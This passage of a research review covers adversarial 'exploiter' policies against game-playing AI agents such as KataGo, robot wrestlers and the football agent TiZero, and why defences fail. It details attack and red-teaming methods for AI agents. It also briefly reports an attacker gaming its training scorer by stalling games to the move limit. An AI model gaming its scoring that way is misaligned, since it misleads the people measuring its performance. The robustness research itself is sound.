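The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses. Gleave and colleagues attacked three humanoid wrestlers from separate training runs. The exploiter learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and in 88% of games one wrestler fell while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, exploiters won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normally trained opponents did. Agents trained with the same method can differ in how easily an exploiter beats them.

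Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against its exploiter. The runner learned to beat it, but a new exploiter trained by the same method won by physically obstructing the runner. These count as two different weaknesses because a human would respond to them differently. The second showed up only after the runner had fixed the first.

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) uses a learned imitation of the opponent to help train the exploiter. It reports significantly higher win rates than earlier methods in humanoid sumo and in a penalty shootout between robots. The earlier exploiters therefore won less often partly because their training was limited.

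*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a language model write the exploiter's reward. In its sumo reward, one part is for staying upright and the other is for fighting. The weight on fighting is

$$0.3 + 0.7w,$$

where $w$ is the exploiter's win rate so far, and the rest goes to staying upright. An exploiter that has won nothing learns mainly to keep its balance, while one that wins half its games gets 65% of the weight on fighting. Like the Minimax Exploiter's reward, this guides the exploiter while it is still losing.

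### Two weaknesses in KataGo

The robots were not especially skilled, so their failures might have disappeared with better training. KataGo was a harder target because it played far better than any human. Wang and colleagues could not see the weights of its network, but they could run the network on any position. Their exploiter used it to predict KataGo's replies when planning moves.

The exploiter's network began with random weights and at first lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues trained it first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as the exploiter improved. They then let KataGo search further ahead before each move. The exploiter could also learn from games it lost, because its training included side tasks such as predicting which player would control each point on the board at the end of the game.

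The first exploiter won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. It exploited the scoring rules KataGo was trained with, under which the game ends when both players pass and an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones. The exploiter secured one corner and scattered stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed while those stones were still on the board, so its area did not count. The exploiter then passed to end the game and won with its corner.

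Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer change the result. The first exploiter lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. A new exploiter, trained in the same way, learned to capture rings of stones. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search, and also beat KataGo without the added rule.

The agent already had the ring weakness, but passing won nearly every game, so training did not push the first exploiter to find it. An exploiter's success therefore shows only the weakness it used, and the agent may have others that take longer to find.

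More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. The exploiter won about 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The exploiter still won 82% of games against a million positions per move and 72% against ten million, each over 50 games. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer.

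A Go expert on the team studied the exploiter's games and learned to use the ring attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. People had played against KataGo and used it for analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before the trained exploiter did.

Without changes, the exploiter trained on KataGo rarely beat other superhuman Go programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Humans who understood the ring attack could adapt it and beat several such programs. This suggests that programs trained by this kind of self-play share the weakness, but that the exploiter's exact moves work well only against KataGo.

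### Agents that are too slow to train against

An exploiter needs millions of training games, and search can make an agent too slow to play that many. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) faced this problem with SearchBot, which takes at least a minute per turn in the seven-player board game Diplomacy. They trained a fast network to imitate SearchBot, then trained exploiters against six copies of the imitation. An equal share of the score would be 14.3%. Exploiters scored at least 42% against the imitation and at least 54% against the network that SearchBot uses to propose moves. The imitation plays worse than SearchBot, so the exploiters may have exploited mistakes that SearchBot would not make. Two leading human players tried to exploit SearchBot itself and scored only 5.7% over 35 games. This makes a simple exploit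 less likely, but a trained exploiter might still have found one that the two players missed.

When more than two agents take part, an attack can also come from one that is not an opponent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a neutral third agent to make others fail. An exploiter that only plays as the opponent could not find such an attack.

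### Would a league have found these weaknesses?

KataGo and the robots learned by self-play without exploiters, so their failures show weaknesses that self-play can leave in an agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that PSRO or a league like AlphaStar's may produce more robust agents than self-play, but would need more computation.

Whether a league's exploiters would have found these particular weaknesses depends partly on how long they train. A main exploiter in AlphaStar's league had about one day per attempt, while the main agents trained for 44 days. We can apply each attack's share of its victim's training to those 44 days:

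| Attack | Cost as a share of the victim's training | The same share of 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Robot contests | 1.5% to 3% | 16 to 31 hours |
| KataGo, early passing | 0.13% | Less than 2 hours |
| KataGo, rings | 14% | About 6 days |

By this measure, a main exploiter would have had time to find the passing exploit and perhaps those against the robots, but would have reset long before it mastered the ring attack. The comparison is loose because the games differ and AlphaStar's exploiters start from a network trained on human games instead of from random weights.

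Starting an exploiter from human play, with a penalty for departing from it, could also make some exploits harder to find. For example, no human blocker would lie on the ground and wait for the runner to fall. Training might still favor such a strategy if it won often enough to outweigh the penalty, but the exploiter would first have to try it and win. Wang and colleagues initialized their exploiter randomly, partly to encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of just becoming a stronger Go player.

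A league has the advantage of repeating the attack. Once a main agent learned not to pass too early, the next exploiter would need a different way to win, as Wang and colleagues' second exploiter did. This only works if training actually removes the weakness. Wang and colleagues first repaired the early passing with a fixed rule, whereas KataGo's later training against ring attacks still left it open to new ones.

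Exploiters must also keep training until the main agents finish, because the agents' weaknesses change. The ring exploiter trained against the final KataGo network also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but did poorly against an even earlier one. An exploiter trained against that earliest version did poorly against both later ones. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that different versions have different weaknesses. A league could therefore fix the weaknesses its exploiters find in the first weeks while the main agents develop new ones.

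### Mapping failures on a football pitch

Trained exploiters usually settle on one way of winning, so they reveal little about how varied an agent's weaknesses are. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, a method that searches for many different situations in which an agent plays badly. The researchers applied it to TiZero, which controls the ten outfield players of a team in a football video game.

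*TiZero* (2023) describes a football agent trained for 45 days, first in easier versions of the game and then against its own past copies. The training chose these opponents partly with the same PFSP weighting as AlphaStar's main agents, $(1-x)^2$, but included no exploiters. The agent won 85% of its games in tests against opponents that included earlier football programs and its own past copies, and it ranked first on a public leaderboard.

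MADRID changes the starting situation instead of training a new opponent. Each situation specifies where the ball and the 20 outfield players are. The method divides the pitch into 160 cells and groups situations by which cell the ball is in. It also uses 51 reference policies: 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three built-in opponents. For each cell and reference policy, it tries to find the situation where TiZero does worst compared with that policy.

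The measure of failure is regret, which is how much better another policy would have done in TiZero's place. If $\tau$ is TiZero, $\rho$ is the reference policy and $V_\theta(\rho, \tau)$ is the result for $\rho$ when it plays TiZero from situation $\theta$, then the estimated regret is

$$V_\theta(\rho, \tau) - V_\theta(\tau, \tau).$$

A goal scored counts as 1, a goal conceded as −1 and no goal as 0. Play stops after a goal or 128 steps, a small part of a full match. For example, if the reference policy scores from a certain position but TiZero, playing against a copy of itself, does not, the regret is 1. If TiZero concedes a goal instead, the regret is 2. The best possible policy might do better than the reference policy, so the true regret can be higher.

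The search starts with random situations. It repeatedly picks a stored one, shifts the players and the ball slightly, and estimates the regret from four repetitions. The new situation replaces the one already in its cell if it has higher regret. Small changes to a high-regret situation often raise the regret further, which is why the method found much higher regret than an otherwise similar search that drew new situations at random.

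TiZero did better than the reference policies in random situations. But in about 90% of the situations that MADRID selected, a reference policy that was weaker overall did better than TiZero. MADRID keeps the highest estimates it finds, and each comes from only four repetitions, so luck probably inflates some of them. The failures were still consistent enough for Samvelyan and colleagues to describe 11 kinds by watching the worst cases. Among them:

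- TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick.
- It shot at its own goal when nobody had forced it to.
- Its defenders could not stop an opponent who moved slowly with the ball.
- It shot while sprinting or from a narrow angle and missed easy chances.
- It hesitated in front of the goal, or failed to pass to a teammate in a better position.

TiZero's inputs mark teammates who may be offside, so its offside mistakes are not due to missing information. More training on such situations could therefore help, unlike with OpenAI Five, whose inputs did not show the area that the Shrapnel spell was hitting. Samvelyan and colleagues proposed further training on the situations MADRID finds, but did not test this.

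The 11 kinds of failure may come from fewer than 11 weaknesses. TiZero's players sprint all the time, and this habit explains both their trouble with slow opponents and their poor shots on the run. MADRID guarantees variety in the ball's position, but it can fill many cells with the same mistake. People still had to watch the games to decide which failures belonged together.

MADRID also doesn't show whether an opponent could exploit a failure, because it can place the players anywhere, including in arrangements that would never come up in a real match. TiZero misses out on a goal when it shoots from a narrow angle and misses, but an opponent may have no way to make it take that shot. The exploiter that beat KataGo started from an empty board and had to create the ring through its own moves, so its wins show that the weakness can decide a real game.

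The two methods could be combined, with MADRID finding a range of mistakes and fresh exploiters then trying to bring each one about from the start of a match. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which includes the TiZero study as a chapter, describes MADRID's search as adaptable to other domains. A league could also use the search to give exploiters different targets. ROA-Star does this with human strategies, but the search would not require a human to have played the strategy first.

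## Why weaknesses survive training against exploiters

Gleave and colleagues retrained their robot runner to fix a weakness, then attacked it again. A second attack like this shows whether training has removed the weakness or has only taught the agent to beat one exploiter. Two later studies ran the same test with stronger defences.

### Training against many attackers at once

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) suspected that agents like the runner stay vulnerable because they practise against too few attackers. They trained an agent against a population of up to 80 opponents, which differed only in their random initial network weights. The agent and the opponents took turns learning to beat each other, with one side frozen while the other trained. The opponents did much the same job as AlphaStar's main exploiters, but without resets. Finally,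 the researchers froze the agent and trained new attackers against it.

The experiments used two small games. In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a light beam. In Simple Push, a defender tries to get close to one of two landmarks while an aggressor tries to keep it away, but only the defender knows which landmark counts. Agents trained for 25 million steps and attackers for up to 50 million, and each setting had 15 attackers.

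In Laser Tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outscore agents trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to outscore agents trained with 80 opponents. But attackers of the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, and by the end of training the self-play agents were doing better against their attackers, on average, than the agents trained with 80 opponents. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an attacker against a self-play agent may be less stable. If so, the attackers' later failures are weak evidence that the self-play agents were robust.

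The population helped more in Simple Push. There, the attack on self-play agents worked only after the researchers added a message channel that had no effect on the game. An ideal player would ignore the messages, but an attacker can use them to confuse an imperfect one. With the channel, attackers playing the defender scored almost twice as much as a normal opponent. Against agents trained with a population, new attackers did only about as well as a normal opponent after 25 million steps. A population of two opponents was enough for this, and 16 worked no better, perhaps because the game has only a few broad strategies.

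Each opponent trained for as long as the agent, so a population of 80 took 81 times as much computation as self-play. In Laser Tag, the extra computation didn't quite double the training an attacker needed.

### Three defences of KataGo

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of protecting KataGo from ring attacks. The first was already part of KataGo's official training. Since December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, had been starting some of its practice games from positions containing rings, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo beat the original ring attacker in 94.1% of games, even without search.

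New attackers could still beat KataGo's December 2023 network. One used rings to win 65% of its games, and another found the exploit in which KataGo gives away two stones. Wu added positions from both to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen to 3%, and the gift attacker's had fallen from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, starting from an older one, and it won 75% of games against the May network. This took 293 GPU-days, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo's training.

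The second defence was the nine rounds of attack and repair. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against the attacker stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the new version of KataGo.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. The researchers trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. They trained it by ordinary self-play, with no special training against rings.

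| Defence | Earlier attacker's win rate | New attacker, 4,096 positions per move | New attacker, 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| More attack positions, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | About 3% | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | Not given | 78% |

Two attackers trained against the final nine-round network, without practising on the versions from earlier rounds, won 81% and 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% and 5% when it examined 4,096. The original attacker won 97% of games against the unprotected 2022 network at 4,096 positions per move, so the defences did help. They also weakened ordinary play, as the unprotected 2022 network beat the nine-round network in 66% of games.

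These tests did not cover the larger network that KataGo began moving to in May 2024. More recent evidence about Go programs is anecdotal. In 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026), a Chinese news report, the champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the strongest programs by pretending to play badly, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The report includes no game records and names no current program, so it doesn't show whether KataGo's later repairs worked.

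*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) trained agents against adversaries in a small grid game, then froze the agents and attacked them. They still scored well, but agents in that version of the game could not react to their partners, which left fewer strategies to defend against. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, the same attack method reduced an undefended agent's score from 240 to 4.6.

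### When exploiters do not find the weakness

A weakness can survive because no exploiter finds it, or because the agent does not learn a general answer to the exploits it meets. Exploiters may miss a weakness because they don't train for long enough. If so, they should find it when they train for longer, with nothing else changed.

The nine rounds against KataGo give this some support. In rounds five, six and eight, the attackers did poorly once KataGo examined 16 or more positions per move. The ninth attacker beat the KataGo versions from all the rounds, including those three, so the earlier attackers' poor results did not show that KataGo had become robust. The ninth attacker had trained for 1,005 processor-days in its round, compared with just over 300 for the attackers in rounds six and eight.

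However, the fifth attacker had trained for 862 processor-days, so training time does not explain everything. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the failed attackers kept refining the first attack that partly worked. They also note that it is hard to tell when an attacker has stopped improving. The original ring attacker improved little for a few hundred processor-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. AlphaStar would reset a main exploiter at its step limit even if it was about to make such a discovery.

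Exploiters could also miss a weakness because they all start from the same point. AlphaStar's exploiters started from human play, and if they stayed too close to it, exploiters with other starting points should find weaknesses that AlphaStar's missed.

An attacker's starting point clearly mattered in Go. When Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from KataGo's own network, its win rate against KataGo stayed flat for 50 million steps, by which time their other attackers had clearly improved. Skill at ordinary Go was apparently a poor starting point for learning to beat KataGo. The gift attacker, the only one that didn't use a ring, started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to use rings. But another attacker that started from the same version still learned to use them.

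None of those attackers learned from human games, so this is only indirect evidence about AlphaStar. A more direct test would be to train exploiters against one frozen main agent, with and without the penalty for departing from human play.

AlphaStar's main exploiters also had to attack agents that were still learning. If this made weaknesses harder to find, the same exploiters should succeed more often against frozen main agents. One comparison from Go fits this prediction. An attacker that trained for 1,098 processor-days against a series of KataGo versions, released over several months, won 27% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker with the same starting point trained for only 293 processor-days against the fixed May 2024 network and won 35% against the December 2023 network.

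Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the long series of opponents and partly to chance, because the slower attacker happened to settle on a narrow form of the ring that was hard to improve. KataGo was frozen whenever the attacker trained, so a changing opponent also can't explain the failures in rounds five, six and eight. The weakness itself changed little, since most attackers could beat all the earlier versions of KataGo as well as the one they trained against.

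Finally, some weaknesses may stay hidden because exploiters keep finding the same easy one. If so, blocking the easy exploit should lead the next exploiter to a different weakness, as it did when Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early.

An exploiter's easiest way to win may not involve a weakness in the agent. During its training, the gift attacker began dragging out games until they reached the move limit, when the training program scored the unfinished position. At one stage, 59% of games ended this way. The researchers worried that the attacker was being credited with wins in positions that it would lose if play continued. They first counted such games as losses for the attacker, which cut the share to 22%. They then penalized them more heavily than any normal loss, and the attacker stopped dragging games out.

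After KataGo had trained against rings, most new attackers still used them. This is consistent with the explanation, because the training had not fully fixed the weakness and rings may still have been the easiest way to win. Most of these attackers had also been trained from an earlier attacker that already used rings.

### The chance that every exploiter misses

How likely is it that a whole league would miss a weakness? Suppose that each exploiter run has a 2% chance of finding it, and that the runs are independent. The chance that 100 runs all miss it is

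$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13.$$

A weakness of this kind would therefore survive 100 runs about one time in eight. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 228 runs. If the agent had 20 such weaknesses, 100 runs would miss between two and three of them on average.

The 2% is only for illustration, since nobody has measured this chance for AlphaStar's exploiters. Independence is also a generous assumption, because runs that start from the same policy tend to explore similar play. Suppose there is an even chance that the shared starting policy puts the weakness out of reach. If it does, no run can find the weakness. If it doesn't, each run finds it with probability 4%. The average chance per run is still 2%, but the probability that all 100 runs miss is now

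$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.96^{100} \approx 0.51.$$

Adding more runs from the same start cannot bring this below 50%. A few runs from different starting points could help more than hundreds of repeats. Czempin and Gleave's opponents started from separate random networks, which probably made them more independent than exploiters that all copy the same human games. But these opponents shared a learning algorithm and a reward, so they could still have missed the same weaknesses.

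The same problem affects tests of finished agents. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched head to head were 28 points apart when each faced an exploiter trained against it. The paper attributes the greater robustness to search during play, but the researchers trained only one exploiter per program, so some of the gap could be due to one exploiter having a luckier run.

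### When the agent does not learn the right lesson

A weakness can survive training if the agent learns to beat only the exploiter that found it. The agent should then beat that exploiter but lose to a slightly different version of the same attack. This happened repeatedly with KataGo. Its defenders quickly learned to beat the latest attacker, usually in more than 95% of games when they examined 256 positions per move, but they remained vulnerable to the next attack. Finding new attacks took much more computation than training against them. Over the nine rounds, the attackers' training took 5,114 processor-days and KataGo's took 282.

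Tseng and colleagues point out that an amateur can defend by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. KataGo had thousands of chances to learn this general defense but instead learned to handle particular shapes inside the ring.

A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might have either one or two bugs that further training could remove, or so many small errors that a new attacker can always find another. The repeated ring attacks look more like the second possibility, but there are signs that the number of errors was falling. The attacker trained up to December 2023 nearly always made the same shape inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had made other shapes less reliable. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a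 full defence, if researchers can find more efficient ways to generate them.

Some repairs also work against new attackers. In Simple Push, agents trained with only two opponents resisted attackers they had never met. The game has far fewer strategies than Go, so those two opponents may have covered most of what a new attacker could do.

An agent may also fix a weakness and later forget the fix, in which case old exploiters should start winning again. This did not happen in the nine rounds, where each version of KataGo still beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. Its training data included games from every round, which probably helped. In AlphaStar, PFSP served a similar purpose by bringing back old opponents when they started to win.

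Training against exploiters can reduce an agent's ordinary skill. After nine rounds of it, KataGo played worse against the version that had not been trained this way, and Czempin and Gleave note that the retrained robot runner did worse against its normal opponent. A designer may therefore stop this training before the agent is robust, to avoid weakening it against other opponents.

### Faults in the network and its inputs

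Some faults may persist however good the opponents are, because the network cannot easily represent the right answer or lacks the information it needs. In those cases, a different network or better inputs should help more than new opponents.

According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo has had at least two such faults. One involved ladders, long chases across the board in which the defender repeatedly escapes capture by one move. The other involved counting the liberties (adjacent empty points) of very large groups. In both cases, Wu wrote ordinary code to work out the answer and gave the result to the network as an extra input.

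Wu has a similar explanation for the ring weakness. He suggests that the network in effect passes information around the ring without detecting when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and greatly overestimate the ring's safety.

The transformer experiment is evidence that the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks. The transformer lost 78% of games to an attacker trained against it, even when it searched 65,536 positions per move. It also lost 2.5% of games to the original ring attacker, which had never trained against it. The vulnerability appeared early in training and grew as the transformer became stronger.

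The transformer had only 16 layers, and a deeper one might do better. But it was still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board, where rings are shorter and having too few layers should matter less. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the cause is either this kind of self-play training, which both programs shared, or deep learning more generally.

Missing information does not explain the gift exploit either. KataGo's inputs mark the moves forbidden by the rule against repeated positions, yet it still gave away stones that the rule stopped it from winning back. A commenter on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go* suggests that the loss lies too many moves ahead for the network to detect. This fits the gift exploit, which is much less effective when KataGo searches further. It is less convincing for the ring attacks that still beat KataGo when it searches 65,536 positions per move.

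Training may remove a weakness even when it depends on an input. In Simple Push, attacks worked when players could choose from 50 or more useless messages and failed with fewer than 25. Removing the message channel would have removed the weakness, but training with two opponents also removed it. OpenAI Five's trouble with the Shrapnel spell was harder to train away because the agent lacked an input.

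### Telling failures of discovery from failures of repair

KataGo first failed to discover a weakness, then failed to repair it. Before the ring attack in 2022, it had not discovered through self-play that rings were a threat. Once its training included rings, it kept losing to new ones. These failures are harder to separate in a league, because discovery and repair happen at the same time. But researchers can use the league's snapshots of its exploiters and main agents to reconstruct what happened.

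To find out why a weakness survived, researchers could first train a fresh exploiter against the finished main agent and identify the weakness it uses. If no stored exploiter used that weakness, the league failed to discover it. If one did, they could play that exploiter against successive snapshots of the main agent to see whether the main agent never learned to beat it, learned and then forgot, or still beats it but loses to the fresh exploiter's version of the same attack.

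These checks show where the process failed but not why. To find the cause, researchers would need to change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Train exploiters for longer against the frozen agent | They find the weakness |
| Shared human start | Keep the training time fixed and vary the starting policy | Exploiters find new kinds of weakness |
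| Moving target | Compare attacks on a frozen agent and a learning one | Attacks on the frozen agent succeed more often |
| Easiest weakness wins | Block the known exploit with a fixed rule | The next exploiter uses a different weakness |
| Narrow repair | Vary the exploit slightly | The agent beats the original but loses to the variations |
| Forgetting | Bring back old exploiters | Some that the agent used to beat now win |
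| Network or inputs | Train on many varied examples, then change the network or inputs | Only the change of network or inputs helps |

Blocking an exploit with a fixed rule is especially useful in experiments because the agent doesn't have to learn a defence. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing early, they could be sure that the next attacker had found something else. Few exploits are simple enough to block this way. Whenever a ring forms, a program could instead hand control to a human-written defence, which would show what other weaknesses exploiters can find.

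Researchers can also place the agent directly in difficult situations, as MADRID did with TiZero. If the agent fails in a situation that league exploiters never reached but learns to handle it after a little practice, the weakness survived because the exploiters didn't find it. If the agent still fails in similar situations after extensive practice, better exploiters alone are unlikely to help.

The FightLadder results do not show which kind of failure was more common there, because the fresh exploiters' win rates do not reveal whether they exploited new weaknesses or used variations on attacks the league had already seen. Researchers would have to compare the fresh exploiters' games with those of the stored ones to find out.
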